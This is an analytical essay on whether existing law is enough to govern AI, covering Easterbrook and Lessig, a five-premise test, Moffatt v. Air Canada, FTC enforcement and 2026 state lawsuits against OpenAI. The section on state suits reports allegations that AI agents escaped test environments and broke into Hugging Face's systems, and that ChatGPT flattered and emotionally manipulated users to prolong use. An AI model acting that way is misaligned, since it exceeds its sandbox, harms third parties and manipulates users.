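# The claim that existing law is enough to govern AI

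## What the claim says and who makes it

Debates about governing artificial intelligence (AI) often center on whether governments need new rules for it at all. A common answer is that they do not, because existing laws against fraud, discrimination, careless injury or attacks on civilians apply to AI as they do to any other tool. Regulators, politicians, business lobbies and diplomats have all made some version of this claim, on matters ranging from loan applications to armed drones.

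Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, said: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books" (FTC, 2023). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tells the financial firms it supervises: "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI." Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, vetoed a bill on high-risk AI systems, writing in the *Governor's Veto* (2025) that "many laws currently in place" protect consumers. In the long-running Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the Russian Federation took the same position in its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021): "We consider the existing legal regulation to be sufficient."

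Khan was warning firms that regulators already had authority over them. She spoke alongside officials from the Justice Department, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and the four agencies pledged to use their existing powers against fraud and discrimination carried out with automated tools. Whether Congress should write more law is a separate question, and a regulator who thought her powers too weak could have said the same thing. The other speakers invoke existing law as a reason to decline extra regulations, a state bill or a treaty.

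The *coverage claim* is that existing law applies to AI, with no AI exemption. The stronger *sufficiency claim* is that existing law controls the risk well enough to make new rules unnecessary. A ban on careless driving covers every driver, but it takes different evidence to show whether the ban would keep the roads safe without licences, speed limits and crash tests.

The Russian paper starts from the premise that international humanitarian law, the laws of war, applies fully to highly autonomous weapons, and immediately adds that this law needs no adapting to them. Most of its support is for the first claim. It argues that the old restrictions bind all weapons and that responsibility rests with the official who orders a system's use. It also argues that autonomy can reduce harm from tired or frightened operators, but this concerns the merits of the weapons more than the adequacy of the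 law. The United States' *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), a statement at the same talks, is more guarded. The American delegation was "not persuaded" that a treaty was necessary and feared fixing conclusions that technology would soon make obsolete. It instead offered a list of good practices on testing, training and legal review. Reuters (2026) reported that both governments still opposed a new binding instrument in March 2026.

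People who claim that existing law is sufficient also tend to give other reasons against new AI rules. The FCA claims only that its existing frameworks mitigate "many" of the risks, and it cites flexibility and growth as further reasons for holding back. Youngkin devoted one sentence of his veto to existing law and most of the rest to startups, jobs and the cost of compliance. Someone could think Virginia's laws have many gaps and still agree with him that this bill cost too much, so an objection to the sufficiency claim does not by itself defeat his case for the veto.

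### The kinds of law involved

"Existing law" is a loose phrase. Legislatures pass *statutes*. Agencies use powers granted by statute to write *regulations*, which bind people much as statutes do. *Guidance* explains how a regulator interprets existing rules and creates no new legal duty.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation that favours relying on existing law, describes all three in American lending law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the statute. Regulation B, which implements it, requires a lender who refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular rejecting the argument that using an opaque model excuses a lender from giving reasons. The circular was guidance on how the Bureau read a duty lenders already had. A regulator can issue guidance quickly, and a successor can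 withdraw it just as quickly. In Geneva, a treaty has roughly the same role as the statute, but it binds only the states that join it.

A *technology-neutral law* regulates conduct or harm whatever tool a person uses, as a ban on deceptive trade does. An AI-specific law singles the technology out. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires bias audits for automated hiring tools, while ordinary employment law forbids discriminatory hiring whether a manager or a program does it, and one employer may have to obey both. Many old laws fit neither category because they were written for an older arrangement. A US vehicle standard requires a brake that works by foot, and aviation rules require a pilot to hold a medical certificate. ICLE, though a committed defender of existing law, wants regulators to rewrite such rules because they obstruct driverless cars and pilotless aircraft.

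Laws also differ in when they apply. An *advance rule* is a duty that someone must meet before any harm happens, such as testing, licensing or disclosure. For example, a company that wants to sell a high-risk medical device in the United States must first show the Food and Drug Administration, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. *After-the-fact liability* is a duty to pay, or a punishment, once somebody has proved that harm happened. Most of tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, works this way. An advance rule burdens careful and careless firms alike, and the people who write it have to guess where the danger lies. Liability avoids that guesswork, but it protects the first victims only to the extent that the fear of paying makes firms careful.

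Laws and bills also differ in who can enforce them. In public enforcement, an agency or prosecutor brings the case and can often demand documents before anyone has sued. In a private lawsuit, the injured person brings the case, so she must know what happened to her and be able to afford a lawyer. The Virginia bill gave enforcement to the state's attorney general, according to the law firm Steptoe. *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* (Rinehart, 2025) describes a Texas bill from the same season that would also have let private litigants sue over AI systems it banned outright.

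Much of the dispute over "new law" is about timing. The laws that defenders of the claim cite most often, against fraud, discrimination and defamation, apply regardless of the technology used and penalize conduct after the fact. The bills they oppose consist largely of requirements to be met in advance, such as impact assessments, risk reports and audits.

### Easterbrook, Lessig and the law of the horse

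The dispute is older than today's AI. In 1996 the University of Chicago invited Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge who also taught there, to speak at a conference on the law of cyberspace. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) compared the subject to a course on horses. Many legal cases involve horse sales, races, kicks and veterinary care. But he argued that a course on those cases would be shallow, because kicks belong to tort law and sales to commercial law, and a student who read only the horse cases would understand neither. He thought even a future horse trader would do better to study the general rules.

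Besides his point about teaching, Easterbrook made one about law-making, based on how little lawyers, himself included, knew about technology. He expected his own knowledge of computer networks to be out of date in five years, if not five months. He also thought lawyers' predictions about technology were mostly wrong, so any law they tailored to it would fit something imaginary. His example was the photocopier. One appeals court had just ruled that a company's researchers could not freely copy journal articles, another court had earlier gone the other way, and the Supreme Court had split four to four on the earlier case. If judges could not settle the law for a machine that everyone understood, he doubted they could do so for one that was changing so fast. His advice was to do "by and large, nothing," and after that to "keep doing what you have been doing." He accepted that cheap copying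 might tempt more people to break the law and might justify more prosecutors, but he saw no reason to change what the law forbids.

Easterbrook did not admire the law as it stood, though. He asked why patents should last seventeen years and why copyright took the form it did, and had no answer. He wanted clearer rules, property rights in internet domain names, and technical standards that would let each file carry its own terms for copying. He argued that people with clear rights can bargain their way out of a legislator's mistakes. This works when the parties can deal with each other, as publishers and readers can. But much of the argument about AI concerns people who can't, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless car, who had no way to bargain with its maker beforehand.

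Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who was then Easterbrook's colleague, was in the room. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) accepted Easterbrook's test, that a specialised subject should throw light on law as a whole, and tried to meet it. He argued that four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets, and what he called architecture, the physical world as people find it or build it. Online, the architecture is code, the software and hardware that determine what a user can do. A lawyer who looks only at the legal rule misses the other three constraints, and the rule may depend on them.

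Lessig's example was the sale of pornography to children. A shopkeeper can obey a ban because a child at the counter looks like a child. The ban would be nearly useless without that fact, though legislators never had to write it down. A website of the 1990s received the same request from a child as from an adult, so the same ban would have protected far fewer children there. Lessig made a similar point about privacy. A shopper would notice a guard who followed her round the store timing how long she looked at each shelf, and she could walk out. A website can do this unseen, so she never gets the chance to refuse. Since people write code, governments can also press them to rewrite it. Lessig therefore saw that governments could either change the law to suit the technology or use law to change the technology, a choice Easterbrook had not considered. He did not argue for any particular regulation.

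Easterbrook had in mind a technology that makes familiar acts cheaper, and Lessig one that removes a fact on which a general rule had tacitly relied. AI does both. Khan's warning that AI tools can "turbocharge fraud" describes Easterbrook's situation, since fraud becomes cheaper and more common but is still fraud. The duty to explain a refusal of credit is closer to Lessig's. It presumes that a lender has reasons available, and ICLE points out that deep neural networks do not produce transparent ones. The Bureau's circular put the burden on lenders and their models, while ICLE sees a mismatch in the rule and lists financial services among the fields whose regulations need modernising. Both accept that the law applies, but they disagree about whether lenders or the rule should change.

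### Today's defenders

American think tanks and advocacy groups, most of which oppose state AI bills, have taken up Easterbrook's argument. Andrew Clearwater, a partner at the law firm Dentons, explicitly connects that argument to AI in *No new acronyms required*. He tells companies that privacy, civil rights and consumer protection law already govern their use of AI, but allows for "carefully scoped add-ons where gaps are undeniable", a concession he associates with Lessig.

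The preference for general principles continues in the argument for technology-neutral law. The libertarian Cato Institute argues that laws focused on the harm or the wrongdoer adapt better than laws written around a tool. One of its examples is the lawyers who filed briefs containing court cases invented by an AI system, whom judges punished under ordinary standards of professional conduct. The institute also quotes the line that there is no AI exemption, which it credits to Rohit Chopra, then head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The line was a regulator's warning to firms, but the institute takes it as a sign that existing law probably deals with many high-risk uses already, and so as a reason for legislators to hold back.

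Easterbrook's humility about prediction now has an economic argument behind it. ICLE and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, both borrow the idea of option value from finance. A firm that can invest now or later may gain by waiting if it will learn something in the meantime, and it loses that chance if it commits early. On this view, legislators are in the same position, and those who act too soon will burden harmless uses while missing the dangerous ones.

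ICLE's chief precedent is a 2004 US statute on commercial spaceflight, which for years barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing safety regulations for human spaceflight unless a serious incident occurred. Operators stayed liable in tort. The statute is a good example of patience, but Congress also set rules in advance. Operators needed licences, had to warn passengers of the risks in writing and had to obtain their consent.

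The free-speech organisation FIRE has its own reason for restraint, which is the effect new rules would have on speech. Its *AI is new — the laws that govern it don’t have to be* treats AI as a tool of communication, like the typewriter, and warns that liability for discriminatory output would lead developers to cripple their models rather than risk an answer that somebody finds offensive. That objection would stand even if existing law failed to address serious harms.

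These groups claim less than the Russian delegation did in Geneva. Rinehart would have legislators fill gaps in consumer and anti-discrimination law. FIRE is open to targeted fixes and cites a Utah statute that stops anyone from escaping liability by blaming a generative AI system. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), in a letter urging Youngkin to veto the Virginia bill, recommended relying on existing laws first and adopting new ones only if those fail to address the harm. This makes the sufficiency of existing law a presumption that evidence can overturn. ICLE, however, would limit who may act on that evidence. It asks Congress for *pre-emption*, the overriding of state law by federal law, so that states could still enforce their general statutes but could no longer regulate how companies design and train AI models.

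## The argument step by step: from "the law applies" to "the law is enough"

We need to state the two claims more exactly to know what evidence could overturn the presumption that existing law is enough.

A lawyer can usually check the coverage claim, that a rule applies to a kind of conduct, by reading the statute and the cases. The sufficiency claim is that existing rules, as people actually enforce them, keep a risk low enough that a new rule would not be worth having. Checking that also requires knowing who finds out about breaches, who can afford to sue and what happens to the firm that loses.

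Imagine a state that bans discriminatory lending with no exemption for algorithms, but has no staff to investigate lenders and gives rejected applicants no way to see how a lender scored them. The ban applies to every loan but may protect almost nobody. A law can also apply where it should not. In Colorado, a drunk passenger may be legally responsible for a death as an impaired driver if their fully self-driving car malfunctions and kills someone. In both cases, the law has no AI exemption. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) similarly distinguishes uncertainty over whether a rule applies to a new technology from uncertainty over whether the result is desirable.

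So the argument needs more steps. Its defenders seldom write them out, but the version that best fits what they say has five premises, which have to hold for each risk separately:

1. *Reach.* Some existing law applies to the conduct that creates the risk.
2. *Standard.* That law gives a clear answer about what is lawful, and the right one.
3. *Proof.* Somebody can detect a breach and prove it.
4. *Remedy.* The remedy is large enough, and comes soon enough, to repair the harm or deter it.
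5. *Cost.* A new rule would cost more than it would add.

The coverage claim is only the premise that existing law applies to AI. The cost premise can also be made alone, as it is in most of Youngkin's veto statement, but on its own it is not an argument that existing law is enough.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The argument works well in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to its reply, a customer who had already travelled could still get the lower rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid full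 price for the flights there and back, applied for the refund within a week, and later learned from employees that Air Canada did not accept such claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page with the correct policy. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

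Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to the tribunal, an online body in British Columbia that handles some disputes worth up to C$5,000, according to the law firm AHBL's note *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, though Moffatt had not used the term. To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance had caused a loss.

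Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page. Rivers answered that it had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline's last defence relied on contract terms it never produced.

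Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, which with interest and C$125 in tribunal fees came to C$812.02. (The fares and taxes he listed actually give damages of C$670.88. He made two slips in addition, of C$10 each, and both went against Moffatt.)

### Testing the premises

Rivers had no trouble with *reach*, because negligent misrepresentation concerns the care a business takes over its statements, however it makes them. Dickinson (2026) makes the same point about defamation in *Law Proofing the Future*, a full scholarly defence of relying on general law. A defendant is liable for publishing a damaging falsehood with the required degree of fault, even if no human composed the words. He cites a 1983 Georgia case about a telephone directory that misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The same questions of publication and fault arise when a language model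 invents a criminal record for someone.

A lawful harm would refute this premise. *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) reviews American law sector by sector and identifies one in insurance. Every state forbids insurers to discriminate by race or religion, but most do not forbid *proxy discrimination*, in which an insurer uses other data that correlate with the forbidden trait. A model could predict a customer's religion accurately enough to set prices by it, even if no one had recorded it. This may be legal in most states, which puts even the claim that existing law applies in doubt.

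The case for the *standard* premise is that broad legal tests adapt well. An English court asked in 1837 whether a farmer had kept his hayrick with ordinary prudence, and American courts later asked much the same about elevator owners. Moffatt's case was easier than either, because it was obvious that a company should describe its own refund policy correctly.

The test is harder to apply when software removes something that a legal concept depends on. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices. Many landlords now set rents with programs that analyse their competitors' data, and it is unclear whether landlords who follow the same program's advice have agreed to anything. Babwah Brennen and colleagues cite a Biden administration estimate that such pricing cost affected renters an average of $70 a month, for a total of about $3.8 billion in 2023. Courts may settle the point,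 but until they do, landlords and tenants won't know what the law requires.

Other rules are clear but give the wrong answer. Defenders of existing law have collected much of the evidence for this themselves. *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Fruits, Sperry and Stout, 2025), which calls for rewriting rules on brakes and pilots, describes General Motors' January 2018 request for an exemption for a self-driving car. The regulator took fifteen months to seek public comment, and the company withdrew its petition in 2020 before receiving a decision. The paper describes a similar problem with medical software, where each improvement that an algorithm learns may count as a modification that needs fresh review.

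Moffatt was lucky on *proof*, because he had a screenshot of the false statement and the page that contradicted it belonged to the same airline. Nobody had to examine the software, and Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was. When the airline offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, the tribunal drew an *adverse inference*, that is, it assumed the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way. The best reason for optimism about proof is that courts have long dealt with defendants who hold the evidence, and can draw inferences against those who don't produce it.

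Those methods are harder to apply in Dickinson's example of a self-driving car that swerves to avoid a nonexistent obstacle and hits another vehicle. The cause might be a coding choice, the training data or an unforeseeable interaction between subsystems, and he accepts that traditional ways of finding fault work less well here. Many people never look for a cause, in part because they may not know that an AI system was involved. In 2025 no state required insurers to tell customers that an AI system had helped to set their premium or review their claim.

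A small number of lawsuits is weak evidence for this premise, because people who cannot tell they were harmed do not sue. Audits would be more informative. If inspectors sampled a hundred lenders and found many more violations than borrowers had reported, the premise would fail for lending. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, suggest asking whether anyone can observe compliance, which agency will enforce the rule and with what budget, and whether the penalty is enough to deter. They also point to research finding that the certainty of punishment deters crime far more than the severity does. If so, heavier fines will not make up for a regulator who rarely catches anyone.

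The *remedy* premise is strongest when money can put things right, as a refund could for Moffatt even after fifteen months. Damages also warn other firms, which is why Curl and Rozenshtein regard tort liability as partly preventive. Still, C$812 is a trivial sum for an airline. If the chatbot gave other bereaved travellers the same answer, the ruling paid them nothing, and each would have had to bring a separate claim. Curl and Rozenshtein note that this approach suits people with clear injuries and good lawyers better than large groups who have each lost a little. They would also prefer prevention where the harm is irreversible, as when a fake video sways an election.

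Dickinson proposes private insurance for people who cannot show that anyone wronged them, and he considers it more efficient than making companies pay regardless of fault. Insurance might well compensate the victims, but it gives the company whose system caused the accident no reason to be more careful, so it meets only half of the remedy premise. Evidence against that premise would include firms that repeatedly pay damages without changing their behavior, victims whose losses are too small to be worth a lawsuit, and injuries that no payment repairs.

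Defenders of existing law have put most of their effort into the *cost* premise. Dickinson shares Easterbrook's doubts about lawmakers' foresight, and adds that large companies will shape new rules to suit themselves and that agencies will be slow to update them. He offers elevator regulation as a warning. American states passed detailed laws on rope strength, brakes and the age of operators, and in 1901 Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Union members in St. Paul were soon planning to stop anyone without a licence from operating elevators. Fruits and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost firms more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses.

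Both examples show that a new law can be foolish or expensive. But the trillion-dollar figure is the cost of having many different state laws, so it is a poor guide to the cost of one national rule. The oddity of Minnesota's statute is also no evidence of whether the laws on ropes and brakes saved lives, which would take accident figures from before and after. To refute the cost premise, a critic needs to show how much harm a particular rule prevented and how much it cost. For Moffatt's problem, that comparison probably favours the defenders. A law requiring every shop and airline to certify its customer-service chatbot in advance would cost a lot and spare only a few people a small claim, unless such errors turned out to be far more common than anyone has shown. Waiting might also teach legislators which errors matter, as Rinehart argues.

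### From "there is a gap" to "we need an AI statute"

Supporters of new legislation can make a similar leap. They find a case in which one of the premises fails and conclude that legislators should pass a law about AI, when a much smaller change might fix the problem.

An older review gives an idea of how often that might be true. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a researcher on AI governance, searched the academic literature for gaps where American regulation had not kept up with AI, or would not. He found fifty, described in Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*. In 42 percent of them the problem was uncertainty about how to classify the technology, in 26 percent it was rules that covered the wrong cases or missed the right ones, and in 20 percent it was rules that AI had made or would make obsolete. Only 12 percent, or six gaps, were novel problems that demanded government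 action of their own, and Gutierrez thought that adapting existing policy could solve even those. However, his count doesn't reflect how serious each gap is. A single novel gap could do more damage than all twenty-one cases of uncertain classification, and a sample of published articles can contain only the gaps that scholars had already noticed.

When a law applies but firms are unsure how to comply, the simplest remedy is guidance. Fruits and colleagues, who see no need for new AI laws on discrimination, want the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to say which statistical tests it accepts as evidence that a hiring tool is fair. They also propose safe harbours, promises not to prosecute firms that follow specified practices. Withdrawing guidance need not change the law. In May 2024 the US housing department explained that the Fair Housing Act covers biased tenant-screening software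 even where no one intended the bias. President Trump later ordered agencies to rescind actions taken under the Biden order that had led to this guidance. Babwah Brennen and colleagues expect this to have little practical effect, because a Supreme Court precedent supports the same reading of the Act.

If a rule is clear but nobody enforces it, the solution is more money and staff for enforcement. Texas, for example, launched an initiative in 2024 to police AI risks under its existing consumer protection law. A new statute would not help an agency that cannot enforce the old one, and might add to its workload.

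Where victims cannot prove their case, courts or legislators can change the rules of proof. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court presumes negligence if that kind of accident ordinarily happens only when someone in the defendant's position has been negligent, and the defendant must then show otherwise. Dickinson cites the litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly, in which a federal court let the claims proceed although the plaintiff's expert could not identify the precise software bug. He also mentions strict liability, which would make a company pay for physical injuries without proof of fault. Another option he mentions is a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to call an AI system reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of everyone who does the task, humans and machines together.

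Dickinson's position is most open to challenge where he treats these as options that existing law already contains. A court that adopted strict liability for self-driving cars would impose a duty that their makers do not have today. To the company paying the damages, this would be a new rule whether a judge or a legislature made it. Dickinson says that new technology often requires legal innovation, and he mainly opposes statutes written for one technology. A critic who wants a general change in the burden of proof may therefore largely agree with him.

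Legislators can also amend existing law. California did this with Assembly Bill 1008, which clarifies that the state's privacy act covers personal information in the output of AI systems. Tennessee's ELVIS Act extended artists' existing rights over the commercial use of their identity to AI-generated voices. Fruits and colleagues similarly want Congress to define "driver" to include an automated system that can do all of the driving. *Recurring Dilemmas*, an article by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses on why law struggles to keep up with technology, treats rules that cover too much or too little as a common problem, separate from the possible need for a law aimed at the technology itself.

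A separate AI statute makes most sense when there is no existing duty to clarify, fund or amend. In 2025 California and New York each passed a law making the largest AI developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, which neither negligence nor fraud law had required. A new statute must still meet the same tests as the law it supplements. Colorado enacted its law on high-risk AI systems in May 2024 but then postponed it to June 2026, so residents had to rely on older law for two years. Someone must also be able to detect and penalise breaches. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a rule nobody can meaningfully enforce may be worse than none, because it burdens the firms that comply and leads everyone else to think somebody is watching.

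## Coverage: consumer protection law and AI products

The main duty in American consumer protection law is so broad that it is hard to name a duty the law lacks. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce without listing them. When Congress founded the commission in 1914, it considered listing the unfair methods of competition it wanted to stop, but decided against it because businesses would invent new ones as soon as the list was finished. In 1938 Congress extended the section to practices that harm consumers, again in general terms.

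Broad standards of this kind apply well to new products because they depend on what happened to the customer. A ban on misleading customers covers any seller making a claim that someone might believe, whether the product is patent medicine or software, whereas a rule requiring a foot brake assumes a human driver. But broad standards are also vague, so a company cannot look up in advance whether a particular design is "unfair", and two sets of commissioners can interpret the word differently.

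### Deception and unfairness

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a company's representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. Sellers must also have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them.

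Consumer protection law fits many AI products easily. In April 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general text, little better than chance. The case didn't require anyone to explain how the model worked, because the advertised figure was a representation that a reasonable buyer would have believed, and accuracy is the reason to buy a detector.

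A company that makes no claims about its product can still break the law if its practices are unfair. Under a definition Congress added to the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC therefore has to show the injury and weigh it against the benefits.

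In April 2023, Khan and officials from three other agencies issued a joint statement that relied on this breadth and on the breadth of civil rights law. They said an automated system can run into trouble under existing law because of its training data, its opacity, or a design that ignores how people will actually use it. The FTC also reminded firms that it had already made some of them destroy algorithms trained on data they should never have collected.

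Eight months later the FTC announced its case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble. Employees who received an alert followed customers, searched them or called the police. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy, had loaded it with poor images and had trained its staff badly. Over five days, the system produced more than 900 alerts for the same person in over 130 stores. Employees stopped and searched an eleven-year-old girl after a false match. The searches and accusations injured customers, who could not avoid them because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system. Testing and training would have prevented much of the harm while keeping the protection against theft.

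Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted an order that banned it for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The order also required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and to run a testing and monitoring programme for any similar system it used later. Rite Aid paid no penalty, and the order came more than three years after it had switched the system off.

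Rinehart cites this settlement as confirmation that anti-discrimination law covers AI. The settlement is a weaker precedent than that suggests, because the FTC pleaded unfairness rather than a breach of a discrimination statute, and no judge ruled on the theory. It better supports another argument for existing law, that an after-the-fact case can lead to duties resembling an advance rule, such as testing before use. But those duties bound only one retailer, and only after its customers had already been searched.

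In September 2024 the FTC announced five more cases under the name Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's. It paid $193,000 and had to warn past subscribers about the product's limits. Three other businesses, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, had sold people online shops that AI would supposedly make profitable. The FTC put customers' losses at $25 million or more for Ascend and more than $15.9 million for FBA Machine. These three cases fit Easterbrook's argument because they were ordinary business-opportunity frauds that used AI as a selling point, and existing law clearly covers them.

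The fifth company, Rytr, sold a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews. A subscriber typed in a few words, and the program wrote a review with details the subscriber had never mentioned. Some subscribers generated tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC argued that Rytr was giving others the means to deceive, and its order barred the company from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews.

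### The states

Every state also has its own consumer protection statute, which the state's attorney general can usually enforce. In April 2024 Andrea Campbell, the attorney general of Massachusetts, published an advisory on how the state's 1967 consumer law applies to AI. Her examples of unlawful conduct included falsely claiming that a system is fully automated or free from bias. Rinehart considers the advisory a model because it clarified the law without changing it. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle Campbell's allegations that its underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

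Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, issued two advisories in January 2025 on how the law applies to AI, one of them on health care. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and the word "unlawful" lets the state treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition. Bonta's general advisory also described AI statutes that California had just passed, so he was asserting that existing law covers AI without claiming that the older law was sufficient.

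The largest test so far began on 14 October 2026, when the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each in its own state's courts. The states share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages of text (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. They cite conversations that encouraged suicide or violence, dangerous medical advice, and designs that flatter users and mimic emotion to keep them talking. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young users and that no system is perfect.

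The general consumer statutes in these states are more than fifty years old. Iowa passed its Consumer Fraud Act in 1965, and Arizona passed a similar act in 1967. The Arkansas Deceptive Trade Practices Act and the Idaho Consumer Protection Act date from 1971, the Kansas and Montana acts from 1973, and the Nebraska and West Virginia acts from 1974. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia each allege a breach of their consumer fraud acts.

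Arizona's case against OpenAI shows how far lawyers can take such a statute. Zweifel-Keegan groups the state's theories in *A view from DC*. Arizona alleges that OpenAI acted deceptively by making false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers and human oversight, and by hiding the features that make users dependent. It alleges that the company acted unfairly by selling an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks, and that ChatGPT's unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice is also unfair. Finally, it alleges deception over "rogue" AI agents that escaped their test environments and hacked other systems.

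The standard is hard to apply to the claim about rogue agents. In July 2026 an OpenAI model or agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A group of attorneys general warned OpenAI in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes. But the direct victim was another company, and the intrusion did not depend on any customer believing anything. A deception claim can cover what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards. If OpenAI had said nothing about them, the states would have had to make the harder argument that its silence was misleading or its testing unfair. Iowa's separate count about the testing of autonomous agents comes closer to the actual problem.

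Two of the states also relied on newer laws. Arkansas added common-law claims of negligence, public nuisance and defective design, and sued under its recent children's and teens' online privacy act. Montana used its privacy law, which forbids companies to use design features that significantly prolong a minor's use of a service without consent from the minor or, for a child, a parent. Arizona has to persuade a court that a design meant to hold a teenager's attention is unfair, while Montana, under its privacy law, only has to show that the feature had that purpose and that nobody consented. Neither privacy law is specific to AI, so they support technology-neutral law, but their recent passage weakens the case that no new law was needed.

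No court has tried any of the eight cases, which are seven weeks old. Florida's case is further along. The state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, with ten counts that include deceptive trade practices, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On 28 September it asked for a temporary injunction, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the matter as still under deliberation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging deceptive safety claims and public nuisance, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Texas has also sued under its consumer protection laws. These suits are good evidence that attorneys general think existing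 law applies to chatbots, but it is still unclear whether judges and juries will agree.

If the states win, the remedies could be severe. Arkansas wants $10,000 for each violation and a pause on testing advanced models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. A pause until OpenAI adopts specified safeguards would amount to an advance rule for the company. A single state judge would set that rule in a dispute over fifty-year-old statutory language, and OpenAI's competitors would not have to follow it. OpenAI made much the same complaint, saying it wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Platformer, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

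### Who holds office

The FTC's Rytr order lasted about a year. Two of the five commissioners had voted against it in 2024, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chair in January 2025. In his dissent, he objected to holding a company responsible for a tool with lawful uses because customers might misuse it. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members, and that July his AI Action Plan called for the FTC to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the commission reopened the Rytr case and set the order aside, finding that the original complaint had not shown a violation of Section 5.

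Neither the statute nor Rytr's conduct had changed, yet a company in Rytr's position would have received opposite answers in 2024 and 2025. The *standard* premise, which requires existing law to give a clear answer, therefore failed for this product. Ferguson's supporters can fairly say that the commission was correcting an overreach, and the Cato Institute warns that zealous readings of general law can amount to overregulation, but a correction of this kind still means that the law had not given companies a clear answer.

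The change of leadership at the FTC put in doubt a toolmaker's liability for what its customers do, but commissioners of both parties agree about plain deception. Under Ferguson, the FTC finalised the DoNotPay order in February 2025 and brought the Workado case two months later. It opened an inquiry into the effects of chatbots on children in September 2025. On the day the eight states sued, it reportedly sent the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than fifty pages each for documents on security incidents and safeguards.

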